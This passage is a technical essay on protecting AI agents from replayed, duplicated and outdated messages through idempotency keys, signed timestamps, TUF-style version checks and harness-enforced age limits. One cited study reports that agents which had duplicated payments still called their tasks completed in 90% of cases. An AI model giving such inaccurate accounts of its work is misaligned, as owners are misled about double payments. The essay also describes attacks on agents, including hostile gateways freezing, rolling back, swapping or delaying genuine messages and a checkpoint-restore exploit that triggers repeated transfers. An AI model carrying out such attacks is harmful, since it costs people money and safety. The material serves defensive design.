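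Suppose the first server gives 10:00:00 and the second, queried afterwards, gives 9:58:00, each with a margin of three seconds. At least one must be wrong, because time cannot have gone back nearly two minutes. The client can send both signed responses to whoever maintains the server list, and the linked nonces prove their order. The second pass catches the opposite case, in which the server with the slow clock was queried first and its answer looked consistent with the later ones.

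In March 2026 the Roughtime specification was awaiting publication as an experimental document. Ladd and Dansarie also propose Roughtime for getting the first time estimate a computer needs to check an NTS server's certificate. Accuracy to within a few seconds is enough for that check and for most validity windows.

Authenticated time protects only the clocks that use it. In the earlier example, a worker with a perfect clock would still have installed build 7, because the planner's clock was wrong. An operator who relies on timestamps therefore has to secure the senders' clocks as well.

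### Jobs that outlast the window

A five-minute window works when the sender signs a message just before the receiver checks it. With agents, the delay between signing and checking is often longer, because a delegation message may wait in a queue, an action may need approval from someone who is away, or a task may take days.

Suppose that at 17:00 on Friday a planning agent signs an order to migrate a database. The worker's harness may start only after an engineer approves the order, at 9:00 on Monday, when the message is 64 hours old. If the harness checks the timestamp only when the work is about to start, it will reject a legitimate order.

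One answer is to lengthen the window. With Mitchell's rule, only the past side needs to grow to 64 hours. At 50 messages a second, the cache would hold about 11.5 million entries, or a manageable 370 megabytes or so at 32 bytes each. The bigger problem is that a gateway could withhold the order on Friday and deliver it at any time during the weekend, even after the planner had changed its plans. A receiver that lost its cache would also have to refuse messages for 64 hours instead of ten minutes, or find another way to recognise the old ones.

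The planner could instead sign the order again on Monday, just before delivery. This keeps the window short, but the planner must be running then and have access to its key. Neuman considers a similar arrangement for Kerberos, in which clients would keep obtaining new short-lived tickets, and rejects it because each client would need long-term access to its secret key.

If the queue's software automatically re-signs old orders, the new timestamp shows only when the queue sent them, and a decision the planner made on Friday looks as if it was made on Monday. Whoever re-signs an order should first check that it still stands, and should include the time of the original decision in the signed data. Where possible, it is simpler to sign the order only after the engineer has approved it. The wait for approval then comes before the timestamp and doesn't use up any of the validity window.

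Kerberos has two kinds of ticket for long waits, one of which is the renewable ticket. It has an early expiry time and a final one. Before the early expiry time, the client presents the ticket to the central server, which issues a new ticket with a later expiry time and a new session key. The server can first check a list of stolen tickets, so a thief loses access at the next renewal if somebody has reported the theft. A client that misses a renewal cannot renew the ticket afterwards, so an agent's harness would have to renew it on its own timer during a pause, when the model isn't running.

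A postdated ticket suits jobs that have not yet started. Neuman's example is a batch queue, where a job may wait for hours and storing a working ticket beside it would be dangerous. The central server issues the ticket in an invalid state, and the client has to return it for activation after the ticket's start time. If someone has reported the ticket stolen by then, the server refuses to activate it. For the database order, the planner could likewise issue a permission on Friday that does nothing until the issuing server activates it on Monday.

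A fourth approach sets one time limit for delivering a message and another for acting on it. The planner signs Friday's order with a timestamp and a deadline of Monday at noon. When the order arrives, the worker's harness checks the signature, the nonce and the five-minute window, then stores the order as a pending task. On Monday it checks that the deadline hasn't passed and the task is still pending, performs the work, and marks the task done. A copy that arrives on Friday evening fails the delivery check. The harness can delete the nonce from its cache after ten minutes, because the task record prevents it from carrying out the order twice.

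The delivery check has to happen before the wait, so if the order sits in a shared queue before it reaches the worker, the software at the queue's entrance should check it on arrival. The worker then has to trust that software and the queue's storage, because anyone who could alter a stored task could change its deadline or mark finished work as pending.

| Approach | How long a copied message or credential stays usable | What has to work at the end of the wait | Main weakness |
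|---|---|---|---|
| Long window | The whole window, here 64 hours | The replay cache, with every entry intact | An attacker can deliver an order the sender has since abandoned. |
| Signing again | Five minutes after each signing | The sender or another holder of its key | An automatic signer puts a new date on an old decision. |
| Renewal or activation | Until the current expiry time for a renewable ticket, or never if it is not yet active, once someone has reported the theft | The issuing server | Someone has to notice the theft. |
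| Separate limits for delivery and use | Five minutes for delivery | The receiver's task record | Anyone who can alter the record can change or repeat the task. |

For a single order that has to wait, separate limits seem the best choice, because the planner can go offline and an attacker still has only five minutes. An agent that works for three days and makes hundreds of tool calls can instead combine a longer-lived permission with a new signed timestamp for every call, much as a Kerberos client uses one ticket with many authenticators. The short window then applies to each call, while the permission's expiry date limits the whole task. Neuman and Stubblebine (1993) argue in *A Note on the Use of Timestamps as Nonces* that protocols need timestamps if clients are to authenticate repeatedly without a new request to the authentication server each time.

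## When is a repeated request an attack, and when is it an honest retry?

Suppose an agent asks a payment service to send €500 to a supplier and has no reply after thirty seconds. The request may have been lost, or the service may have paid and the confirmation was lost. The request may also be waiting in a queue, and the service will pay a minute from now. The agent sees the same timeout in all three cases. If it resends the request, the supplier may receive €1,000, and if it gives up, the supplier may receive nothing.

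When a service receives a second request to pay the same supplier €500, the request could be an honest retry, an attacker's copy of the first request, or the payment of a second invoice for the same amount.

The agent could check the list of past payments before retrying. That works if the service has already paid, but not if the first request is still in transit. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that no amount of checking is enough unless there is a known limit on how long a request can stay in transit. Suppose the first request is lost in one case and arrives after an hour in another. Until the hour is up, every check gives the same result in both cases. To guarantee payment within ten minutes in the first case, the agent must send a second request in that time. It will therefore do the same in the second case, and the service will pay twice.

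If the service does guarantee a limit, the agent can wait that long, plus any delay before new payments are listed, and then check the list. According to Li, few services document such a limit.

### How an idempotency key works

An operation is idempotent if performing it several times has the same effect as performing it once. Setting a price to €20 is idempotent, but adding €20 to a bill isn't. An idempotency key lets a service treat several requests for a payment as one payment:

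1. The harness draws a random key, K, for this payment and saves it with the full request before sending anything.
2. It sends the request with K.
3. The service looks up K among the keys this client has used. It finds nothing, so it records K as "in progress" with a digest of the payee, the amount and the other details.
4. The service makes the payment and stores the outcome beside K.
5. If another request with K arrives, the service compares the digests. If they match, it returns the stored outcome and doesn't pay again.

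As with a replay cache, the service has to look up and record the key in one atomic step. It should also save the outcome in the same database transaction as the payment, because if it crashed between the two, neither the service nor the agent could tell whether the payment had gone through. If the money goes out through another bank, the service needs its own idempotency key for the request to that bank.

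*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) found a related fault in a draft called Tempo session, in which the server updates a running total of a client's spending before it returns the response. If the response gets lost and the client retries, a server without a stable record of the first request can count the same spending twice. The proposed repair saves the key, the cost and the result together.

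The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has a draft standard for sending such keys in web requests. Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, recommend these responses:

| Request that arrives | Recommended response |
|---|---|
| A new key | Process the request normally |
| A known key with the same request, after the first one has finished | A response consistent with the request having been completed |
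| A known key with the same request, while the first one is still running | A conflict error (409), after which the client may try again unchanged |
| A known key with a different request | An error (422) |
| No key, where the service requires one | An error (400) |

The draft makes comparing digests optional and leaves the expiry policy for keys to each service. It recommends random keys because an attacker who guessed another client's key might be able to fetch that client's stored outcome. For the same reason, it advises services to combine the key with something that identifies the client.

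The draft has been slow to progress. The previous version (Jena and Dalal, 2025) expired in April 2026. The current one, dated 22 October 2026, is still a working-group document and marks its wording for completed retries as open for discussion. Payment companies such as Stripe and Adyen already use a header with this name, while PayPal and others use different names. A client therefore has to read each service's documentation. If it sends a key to a service that ignores the header, it may get neither protection nor an error.

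### Why a retry needs a new nonce and the same key

Suppose the harness signs each request together with a timestamp, a nonce and the idempotency key K. The service uses a validity window W of five minutes and keeps a replay cache.

| Time | Message | What the service finds | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 10:00:00 | The harness sends the request with nonce N1 and key K | N1 and K are new | Pays €500 and stores the outcome, but the reply gets lost |
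| Friday 10:00:30 | The harness signs the request again with nonce N2 and key K | N2 is new, K is known, and the digest matches | Returns the stored outcome, signed together with N2 |
| Friday 10:02:00 | An attacker sends a copy of the first message | N1 is in the replay cache | Rejects the message |
| Friday 10:20:00 | An attacker sends a copy of the second message | The timestamp is more than 19 minutes old | Rejects the message |
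| Monday 9:00:00 | The harness, restarted after a crash, signs the request again with nonce N3 and key K | N3 is new, K is known, and the digest matches | Returns Friday's outcome, signed together with N3 |

The nonce identifies a message, and the idempotency key identifies an operation. Only someone with the signing key can produce a message with a new nonce, so the service can treat the second and last rows as genuine retries. The service can't determine whether an exact copy came from an attacker or from a network that delivered the message twice, but it can safely reject the copy either way.

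The idempotency key also prevents a second payment when a message is delayed. Suppose a gateway holds back the first message, so the service pays when it receives the second. At 10:03 the gateway delivers the first. Its signature is valid, its timestamp is only three minutes old, and the service has never seen N1, so without K the service would pay again.

Using one value, V, both to detect replays and to identify a payment causes problems however the harness retries. If the harness sends a new V, the service treats the retry as another payment. If it reuses the old V, the replay cache rejects the retry and the harness never receives the outcome.

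If the service returned the stored outcome whenever it received V again, anyone with a copy of the message could fetch that outcome. The replies to every attempt would also carry the same V, so the harness couldn't tell an old reply from a new one. For example, if the service answered one retry with "still in progress", a hostile gateway could deliver that reply again after each later retry.

Nonces and idempotency keys also need different lifetimes. With a five-minute window, the service can delete a nonce after ten minutes. It has to keep an idempotency key for as long as the client might retry, which for an agent may be days. In the table, the service would have paid again on Monday if it had deleted K after ten minutes.

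The digest stored with K must leave out the nonce and timestamp, or every retry would look like a different request. Request binding needs a separate digest, which should include the nonce. The client's signature must also cover K, or a gateway could replace K in an honest retry and cause a second payment.

### A stored outcome is an old response

On Monday, the service by design sends the harness an old response, "paid, remaining balance €2,300". The signature covers N3, so the reply is fresh, but the balance is from Friday and the account may have been emptied over the weekend.

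The agent can conclude that the payment took place, but it should send a new query before it spends any of the balance. The service should include in the signed reply the time of the original operation and a note that the outcome is stored. The draft by Jena and colleagues requires neither. It asks only for a response consistent with the request "being completed according to the user's intent", so a service could return Friday's reply or write a new one.

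Stored failures can mislead an agent too. Suppose the service refuses the payment for lack of funds and stores that outcome. The owner adds money, the harness retries with K, and the service returns the old refusal. The harness needs a new key to attempt the payment again, and using one is safe because the refusal shows that the service made no payment. After a timeout, the harness can't tell whether the service made the payment, so it has to keep K.

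### When the model writes the retry

An ordinary program retries by sending the same variables again. An agent's harness may instead pass the error to the model and let it write a new call. The model might then change "Invoice 114" to "invoice no. 114", or make up a new idempotency key.

Li tested how often agents duplicate an action in a sandbox of six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. The sandbox could lose a reply after acting, report a false error, or deliver a request late or twice. It kept a hidden ledger of every action that took effect. The study covered 25,930 runs with nine recent models.

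The six strongest models checked before retrying, and duplicated an action in 0.5% of runs in which a reply was lost. When the first request was still in transit, they duplicated it in 56% of runs because their check found nothing. When the network delivered a request twice, the action was duplicated in 74% of runs, and the agent saw no error.

Only two of the eleven kinds of action that needed a key accepted one. Li then changed the services so that all of them did, and ran four of the models under both arrangements. These are the shares of runs with a duplicate:

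| Fault | Original services | Keys accepted everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Reply lost after the service acted | 9% | 4% |
| Service reported an error although it had acted | 21% | 6% |
| Request still in transit at the timeout | 61% | 9% |
| Batch half finished at the timeout | 25% | 0% |
| Network delivered the request twice | 74% | 7% |

The models attached keys in 98% of runs without help from the harness. In 432 retries of a request still in transit, the model reused its original key, and none of these produced a duplicate. In another 56 retries, the first attempt had no key, and 68% led to duplicates. The model changed its key in only two retries, for example by adding "-retry1" to the end, and both produced duplicates. A missing key therefore seems to be a bigger problem than a changed one while the first call is still in the context.

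Waiting was a poor substitute for keys. When requests could stay in transit for up to two hours, a harness that waited an hour before checking completed 84% of runs without a duplicate, and runs took 50 simulated minutes on average. With keys available, 92% of runs finished without a duplicate, and runs took under a minute each.

The sandbox injected faults, so these percentages don't measure how often agents duplicate actions in normal use. Most of the instructions also told the agent to do everything exactly once. When Li removed that sentence, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults that an immediate check could resolve.

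In the main experiment, agents that had duplicated an action still reported the task as completed in 90% of cases. To find double payments, an owner has to check the service's records.

Li recommends that the harness keep one key for each intended action and replace any key the model supplies on a retry. The harness shouldn't derive the key from the arguments, because a reworded retry would get a different key, and two honest payments of €500 to the same supplier could get the same key. More simply, the harness can resend the saved request with the same key and a new nonce before it runs the model again. This is safe only with a key. In Li's tests, automatic retries without that protection cut the share of runs completed without a duplicate from 72% to 50%.

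### When an agent returns to a checkpoint

Many agent frameworks save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's state, so that a crash doesn't destroy hours of work. Restoring a checkpoint returns the agent to an earlier state, but it doesn't reverse payments the agent has made since.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026) shows how a dishonest payee could exploit this. An agent makes up a reference number and uses it to send $500 to the payee, Bob. It then asks a service that Bob controls to confirm receipt. The service returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent, and the framework restores the checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent no longer has the first reference in its context, so it makes up another. Because the reference is new, the bank pays Bob again. Bob can repeat the trick, and each transfer looks legitimate in the bank's records.

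They tested this with Claude Code, a coding agent, running the model Qwen3-32B against a simulated bank that checked for repeated references. All ten trials with a restored checkpoint produced a duplicate transfer, and none of the ten trials without a restore did. This comparison shows that restoring caused the duplicates, but not how common the problem is, because they had placed the checkpoint just before the transfer. They also found reports of repeated tool calls or similar side effects for 12 agent frameworks, none of which enforced exactly-once execution of tool calls.

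Besides a model's choice of words, recovery from a checkpoint can cause a duplicate payment. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this in LangGraph, a framework that runs an agent as a series of steps and saves a checkpoint after each one. The paper's invoice agent paid and fetched the receipt in the same step. The attacker controlled the receipt service and made it fail after the payment, so the step never finished and the last checkpoint still showed an approved, unpaid invoice. LangGraph ran the step again, and the agent paid a second time under the same approval because the payment request had no stable idempotency key.

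Changing when the checkpoint is saved doesn't solve this. Wu and colleagues built 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed outside resources, and caused a failure between the action and the record of it. When the agent acted before recording, 90 workflows went wrong on recovery because the agent could repeat an action it had already taken. When it recorded first, 93 went wrong because it could skip an action it had never taken. In a separate test on 1,735 ordinary benchmark runs, they found actions missing from the restored record in only 40, mainly because few tasks affected outside services.

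An idempotency key allows a third order, in which the harness records the key and the full request, acts, and then records the outcome. If it restarts and finds a request without an outcome, it sends that request again with the same key and a new nonce. The service either returns the stored outcome or performs the action for the first time. In the LangGraph example, the harness would have to choose the key during the approval step, because a key generated inside the payment step would change each time the step ran. If users can return to even earlier checkpoints, the harness has to keep this record where restoring a checkpoint won't erase it.

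Sometimes a user goes back to a checkpoint because they want the agent to do something different. Zheng and colleagues propose a log of irreversible tool calls and a small language model that compares each new call with the log. If the new call has the same purpose as a logged one, the agent receives the recorded result. If the purpose differs, the system blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch. They haven't built this, and they acknowledge that the model could make mistakes or be fooled. A harness that resends a saved request under its original key doesn't need this comparison.

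### What MCP leaves to the tool

An MCP server can set a field called idempotentHint on a tool to declare that repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect. As Li notes, the field is only advisory. Clients have to trust the server's declaration, and the field doesn't supply an idempotency key for tools that need one.

An accurate hint that a call is idempotent can help a harness decide whether to retry it, but it doesn't make old messages safe to accept. "Set the live version to build 7" is idempotent, but replaying an old copy of that call after a move to build 8 would undo the move. The server therefore also has to check the nonce and timestamp.

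The 28 July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol makes repeated calls more likely. Previously, a client whose connection broke during a tool call could reconnect and collect the messages it had missed. The protocol's *Key Changes* lists the removal of this feature, so a client that loses the response stream must now send the call again as a new request with a new request identifier. If the call was a payment, the server may already have made it, and the new identifier doesn't link the second call to the first. A payment tool therefore needs an idempotency key among its arguments, and the harness has to send the same key with every retry of that payment.

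The revision also makes some repeats part of normal operation. If a server needs more information, such as a user's confirmation, it returns a result requesting it, and the client sends the original request again with the answers added. If the server stored "confirmation needed" as the final outcome for K, it would keep requesting confirmation after the user had given it. The server should store an outcome only when the operation has finished, and leave the added answers out of the digest it uses to recognise a retry.

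Two months earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had warned more generally in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) that MCP doesn't directly enforce idempotency and leaves it to JSON-RPC, the message format MCP uses, and to message queue specifications. According to the guidance, the responsibility in practice falls to the client protocol, and developers may implement idempotency badly or overlook it. JSON-RPC's request identifier matches a reply to a request but doesn't prevent the request from being executed twice.

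The NSA recommends adding expiry timestamps and replay protection to MCP messages, and cryptographically binding each request to its time and context. It says this should prevent errors such as unintended re-execution. These measures would stop an attacker from replaying a copied request, but an honest retry has a new timestamp, a new nonce and a valid signature, so it would pass every check and could still cause a second payment.

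*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* found the kind of oversight the NSA warns about in a checkout protocol that requires an idempotency key in its ordinary web interface but makes it optional in its MCP version. The paper constructs a valid MCP request that completes a purchase without a key, and uses a formal model to show that replaying such a request could repeat both the payment and the order. It proposes making the key mandatory and tying it to the caller, the tool, the checkout session, the request's digest and the stored response.

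## How can a genuine but outdated tool result mislead a long-running agent, and what prevents it?

An idempotency key keeps a service from making the same payment twice, but it doesn't help an agent decide whether to pay. The agent bases that decision on tool results such as prices, stock levels and security reports, which can be genuine but too old to rely on. An attacker can exploit this by choosing which genuine messages reach the agent and when.

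### Four ways to mislead an agent with genuine messages

In the following cases, a hostile gateway carries messages between an agent and a service. The gateway cannot forge a signature, and the agent's harness checks every signature correctly.

In a freeze attack, the gateway keeps delivering a message after a newer one has replaced it. Suppose a vulnerability service publishes a signed bulletin of all known flaws, and an agent that maintains a website downloads it every hour. On Monday morning the agent receives bulletin 318, which lists no flaw in the website's software. That afternoon the service publishes bulletin 319, which lists a critical one, but the gateway keeps delivering bulletin 318. Its signature is valid and its number is no lower than before, so the agent concludes that nothing has changed and leaves the vulnerable website online all week. A challenge nonce would expose the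 old reply, but the service signs one bulletin for everybody and can't include each client's nonce.

In a rollback attack, the gateway delivers an older version of a tool result than the agent has already seen. Suppose a company signs a list of the packages its agents may install. On Tuesday an agent reads version 42, from which the company has removed a malicious package. On Wednesday the gateway delivers version 41, which still includes the package. Version 41 has a valid signature and doesn't expire until the end of the month, so the harness accepts it and the agent installs the package.

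In a substitution attack, the agent receives a genuine answer to a different query, as with the swapped replies about versions 4.1 and 4.2. Suppose an agent deletes old databases once a backup service confirms that it has copied them. If the gateway swaps a "backup failed" reply about one database with a "backup complete" reply about another, both signatures are still valid, and the agent deletes the only copy of the first database. Request binding would prevent this.

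In a selective delay attack, the gateway needs to hold back only one message. Suppose an agent is installing a new build on 200 servers, ten at a time, while a monitoring service sends it signed reports. The gateway passes on routine reports about disk space but withholds the warning "error rate rising, stop". Every message the agent receives is genuine and recent, so no check fails, and the agent installs the faulty build on all 200 servers. If the gateway delivers the warning twenty minutes late, a harness with a five-minute validity window will reject it as stale. The harness should instead respond to a late warning by querying the monitoring service.

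### How The Update Framework detects freezing and rollback

Software updates have the same problem, and The Update Framework (TUF) is a well-developed solution. Work on the specification began in 2009, building on research by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who had found security flaws in all popular Linux package managers. TUF assumes an attacker who can respond to the client's requests, either from a position on the network or by taking over a mirror (a server that holds copies of the files).

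TUF divides the signed information about software among four kinds of file, each with its own keys:

- The root file lists the keys that the client should trust for the other three.
- The targets file lists the hash and size of each piece of software.
- The snapshot file lists the current version number of every targets file.
- The timestamp file gives the version number and hash of the current snapshot file. An automated process signs a new one frequently.

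Each file also has its own version number and expiry date. To look for an update, the client works through them in order:

1. It records the current time and uses that time for every expiry check in this update.
2. It updates the root file one version at a time. Enough holders of both the old and the new keys must have signed each version.
3. It downloads the timestamp file. If the version number is lower than the stored one, the client reports a possible rollback attack. If the file has expired, it reports a possible freeze attack.
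4. It downloads the snapshot file and compares it with the version and hash in the timestamp file. No targets file may have a lower version number than before, or have disappeared from the list.
5. It downloads the targets file and then the software, and compares each with what the signed files say about it.

The short-lived timestamp file limits how long a freeze can last. Suppose the vulnerability service adopted this scheme and its timestamp files expired after a day. The service would have signed the last file naming bulletin 318 before it published bulletin 319, so the gateway could hide the new bulletin for at most a day.

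The key that signs timestamp files has to be on a connected machine, where it is easier to steal. A thief could use it to prolong a freeze until the snapshot file expired, but not to approve new software.

Rollback protection requires the client to save each accepted file to permanent storage and not delete it just because it has expired. Otherwise, the client would lose its record of the last version it had seen. A VMware blog post on testing TUF clients includes a case in which the client must compare a new timestamp file with an expired one.

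Version numbers also allow what TUF calls a fast-forward attack. An attacker who briefly controls the signing keys raises the numbers far beyond their current values, and clients then reject every later genuine update as a rollback. To recover, the repository replaces the keys, which causes clients to delete their stored timestamp and snapshot files.

Someone who controls the connection can block updates, so the specification doesn't guarantee that a client will get them. It requires the client to detect that it can't update, and leaves the response to the application. It also leaves open what to do for the many users whose clocks are wrong.

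### What carries over to tool results

A service can use the same structure for anything that many agents read, such as bulletins, price lists and company policies. It signs the content when the content changes, and signs a small statement of the latest version every hour or every minute. The harness needs to keep the highest version number it has seen outside the agent's checkpoints, as it does with idempotency keys.

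In TUF's published workflow, a client that receives a timestamp file with the same version number as the stored one ends the update normally, before checking for expiry. A frozen file has the same version number every time, so a harness that copies this workflow should also check the expiry date when the version numbers match.

The Update Framework also prevents mix-and-match attacks, in which a client combines files that never existed together. An agent can make the same mistake without an attacker, for example by combining Monday's stock level with Wednesday's price. If the service includes a version number for its whole database in every reply, the harness can require all the results used for one decision to have the same number.

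TUF's fixed start time doesn't suit a whole agent task. TUF checks expiry against the time an update began, so that a file can't expire halfway through. If an agent worked from Monday to Thursday under the same rule, it would still accept Monday's results on Thursday, even if they had expired. The harness can safely fix the time for a single action, but not for longer.

Selective delay requires an additional defense, because an agent waiting for warnings doesn't send requests. The monitoring service can send a signed, numbered status message every minute, even when it has nothing new to report. In the earlier example, an attacker who withheld only the warning would leave a gap in the numbers, and one who withheld everything would leave the agent without status messages. The harness should pause the installation in either case.

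### Results that age inside the agent

A tool result can be current when the harness verifies it but outdated by the time the agent uses it. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, in which a program checks a condition and later acts as though it still held. In the classic case, a program checks a file's permissions, an attacker swaps the file, and the program then opens it by name. The gap is much longer for an agent, because the model may take ten seconds to choose its next action and a person may take a day to approve it.

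The result may also lose its date. When a long task fills the context, the harness usually has the model summarize it. "On Monday at 9:00, bulletin 318 listed no flaws in version 4.2" can become "version 4.2 is safe". The summary no longer shows that the information is three days old, and the service's signature can't be used to verify it because the signature covers the original bytes.

Some agents also store such sentences in a memory that lasts across tasks, and retrieve those most relevant to the current question. *PACMI* (2026), a design for managing outdated memories, explains that a stale memory can remain highly relevant, so the agent keeps retrieving it. Other memories may depend on it, such as a plan to install version 4.2 on every website. *PACMI* records these dependencies, so that new evidence changes the status of the conclusions as well as the original memory. The old entry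 stays available as history, because it is still true that bulletin 318 listed no flaws on Monday.

### Experiments on the gap between check and use

Research on this flaw in agents is recent. The 2026 survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* lists only two papers in its category for it.

In the earlier one, *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) took 66 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks from an existing benchmark, each with at least two tool calls. They manually marked 56 of the tasks as vulnerable because one call read something and a later call assumed it hadn't changed.

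The study then tested three defences on an agent running GPT-4o. Rewriting the user's instructions reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. A monitor looking for risky pairs of tool calls detected 25% of the vulnerable cases in the benchmark's reference solutions, but only 14% in the agent's own plans. Combining two calls into one tool worked better, cutting the average time between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. With all three defences, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight runs to five over 66 tasks. These figures count opportunities for an attack, not successful attacks.

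Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source web-browsing agents by staging changes in nine constructed cases and five on real websites. In one constructed case, the agent had to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 while the model was choosing its action. Three agents withstood changes in page layout, but all ten failed when a price or another value changed, or when a one-time password expired.

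The defence records changes to the page while the model is working and checks that record just before the agent acts. If the page has changed, the software cancels the action and alerts the user. In tests on one agent, with each of the 14 cases run ten times, every case failed at least once without the defence and none failed with it. The gap between the last check and the action fell from roughly ten seconds to about 0.13 seconds. The defence can also raise false alarms, since a page may change only because it loads a new advertisement.

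### Whether models notice that time has passed

A model that accounts well for elapsed time might avoid some of these errors by itself. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models repeat tool calls when they should. They wrote 1,864 conversations in 76 settings, from archives that hardly change to stock markets, and made three versions of each, with a short, medium or long pause before the user's last question. People judged whether the agent should call the tool again or answer from what it had. The researchers kept the 3,016 samples on which the judges clearly leaned one way.

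In a test of 18 models where guessing would earn 50%, the best model scored just over 55% without timestamps. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65%. Stating the length of the pause helped little. The models called tools more often in longer conversations, which suggests that they used the number of messages as a rough measure of age. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the scores measure agreement with human preference, which isn't the same as being right. Still, a model that does this badly can't be the only protection against old data.

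Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, tested five newer models on a narrower problem. A user has booked an appointment, such as a medical examination on 6 May. Weeks after that date, the user returns to the same conversation and asks how to plan the evening. The agent can read a clock. When the question didn't mention the date, the four models that showed their reasoning read the clock in 157 of 168 responses.

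Checking the current time often didn't prevent outdated advice. Of 346 responses after the appointment date, 342 included the fact that the date had passed in their reasoning. In 116 of those responses, the final answer still told the user to prepare for the appointment. Two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, accounted for 111 of the 116. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never made the mistake in 84 responses, so a newer version of a model can behave quite differently. The conversations were synthetic and in Chinese, and another language model graded the answers.

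Related benchmarks found similar weaknesses. *STALE* (2026) used 400 scenarios in which new evidence contradicts an old memory. It found that models may recognise a memory as outdated without acting on the update, and that they were easily misled by questions that assumed the old information was still true. *ContractBench* (2026) set 33 tasks in which an agent must use something a tool returns unaltered and within a time limit, and found that even frontier models don't do this reliably. In *Words to World* (2026), which tests whether agents time their actions correctly, Claude Code with Opus 5 met every timing requirement in 10 of 15 tasks.

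None of the four main studies (Lilienthal and Hong; Jiang et al.; Cheng et al.; Su et al.) tested signed messages. Signatures would probably have made little difference to their results, because the agents made their errors after receiving genuine information.

### Matching defences to failures

A service should sign two times, the time it observed the data and the time it signed the reply. Suppose a shop's price feed stopped at 6:00 and the shop answers a query at 9:00. If the reply contains only the signing time, a three-hour-old price looks one second old. With both times, the harness can calculate the age that matters:

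age = now − time of observation

If the agent combines several results, the oldest observation determines the age of the conclusion. This relies on the service to report the observation time correctly, and a badly written service might copy the signing time into that field.

The harness can then apply an age limit to each kind of data. It might accept a published regulation for a month, a vulnerability bulletin for an hour and a share price for two seconds. A service can suggest a limit, for instance through MCP's cache lifetimes, but the right limit also depends on how the data will be used. For example, a price from this morning is recent enough for a budget estimate but too old for a payment.

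For a number that has to stay below some threshold, the limit can depend on how close the number is. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, studied approvals that are correct when given but wrong by the time a system acts on them. They divide the distance to the threshold by the average size of recent changes:

estimated time left = distance to threshold ÷ average recent change per unit of time

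If the agent may pay up to €210 and the price has recently moved by €0.50 a minute, the estimate is 24 minutes at a price of €198 and eight minutes at €206. The approval's age also counts from the observation, so time spent reaching the approval uses up some of those minutes.

In five simulated systems, between 3.4% and 24.7% of initially correct approvals had expired after eight simulation steps. The rule reduced this to between 0% and 1.8%. In the one system where Shraga and colleagues also compared performance, a fixed deadline lowered the average score from −960 to −1,200, while the adjustable limit left it unchanged. The approvals in this experiment came from a fixed rule rather than a language model, and the experiment included no attacks.

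The estimate relies on past changes, so a sudden jump can make it wrong. An attacker could also exploit it by freezing the price, which would then appear stable and make the estimated time grow. The rule therefore needs a maximum for that time, which Shraga and colleagues include. It also needs a signed time of observation. The method doesn't work for a result such as "none found", which has no distance to a threshold.

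Before the agent takes an action it can't undo, the harness should fetch the result again with a new nonce. This shortens the gap between reading and acting from hours to seconds, but the data can still change in that time. A conditional write closes the remaining gap for whatever the condition covers. The agent sends a condition with the action, and the service checks the condition and performs the action in one atomic step. On the web, a client can send an If-Match header, which makes the server refuse a change if the stored version is no longer the one the client read. Jiang and colleagues propose something similar for browsers, which would carry out a click only if the relevant part of the page still matched.

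Fused tools are weaker, because the state can change between their two calls unless the service treats both as one transaction. A conditional write also limits the harm from delayed orders. In Gong's attack, the gateway held back an order to deploy build 7 until the worker had installed build 8. If the order had been "deploy build 7 if build 6 is live", the worker would have refused it.

| Defence | What it catches | What it misses |
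|---|---|---|
| Signed time of observation with an age limit | Frozen and delayed replies, old data under a new signature, and results that have aged in the context or memory | Changes within the limit, and a service that misreports the time |
| Rising version number | Rollback, and a missing message if the numbers are consecutive | Freezing, since the number stays the same |
| Signed digest of the request | Substitution | A change in the facts after the service answered |
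| Fetching again before acting | Results that have aged inside the agent | Changes between the new reply and the action |
| Conditional write | Any change to the stated condition, up to the moment of the action | Changes that the condition doesn't mention, and errors in the service's own data |

### Why the harness should enforce the limits

Experiments give little support for the simpler approach of telling the model to watch out for old data. Jiang and colleagues added a warning about page changes to the agent's instructions and measured no improvement. Cheng and colleagues told models to be aware of the time elapsed, with little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped some advanced reasoning models, such as o3, but not most of the others. Text in a web page or tool result could also persuade the model that old data is current, but it would not affect code that subtracts one time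 from another.

Results improved when software compared the dates for the model. Su and colleagues found that putting the current date in the prompt cut the answers that treated a past appointment as upcoming from 71 to 28 in 118 matched pairs. When the harness stated that the appointment date had passed, they fell from 73 to 0 in 123 pairs. However, 102 of 189 answers in that condition used wording associated with a completed appointment, though nobody had told the model whether the user attended. The harness should therefore also state what is unknown, as in "the last bulletin is 26 hours old, and later flaws are unknown".

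Training may reduce the need for a limit in the harness. Cheng and colleagues obtained large gains by fine-tuning small models on their data, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made none of its predecessor's errors. But an operator can change models quickly, and a limit in the harness stays in force when that happens.

The harness also has to identify which results an action depends on. The monitor that Lilienthal and Hong tested inferred these dependencies from tool descriptions and missed most cases. For the few tools whose effects are irreversible, a developer can specify the dependencies by hand. For example, a payment tool can require a reference to a stored, signed quote instead of a price the model supplies. The harness then looks up the quote, checks its age and rejects the call if the quote is too old.

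Someone also has to decide what happens after a refusal. Shraga and colleagues want every approval to include a fallback for when it expires, and they warn that doing nothing isn't always safe. For example, an agent that stops halfway through updating 200 servers leaves the company running two different builds.

### A purchase from price check to payment

Suppose an agent is allowed to buy 20 M27 monitors for at most €210 each. Its harness accepts a price for a purchase only if the shop observed that price within the last ten minutes.

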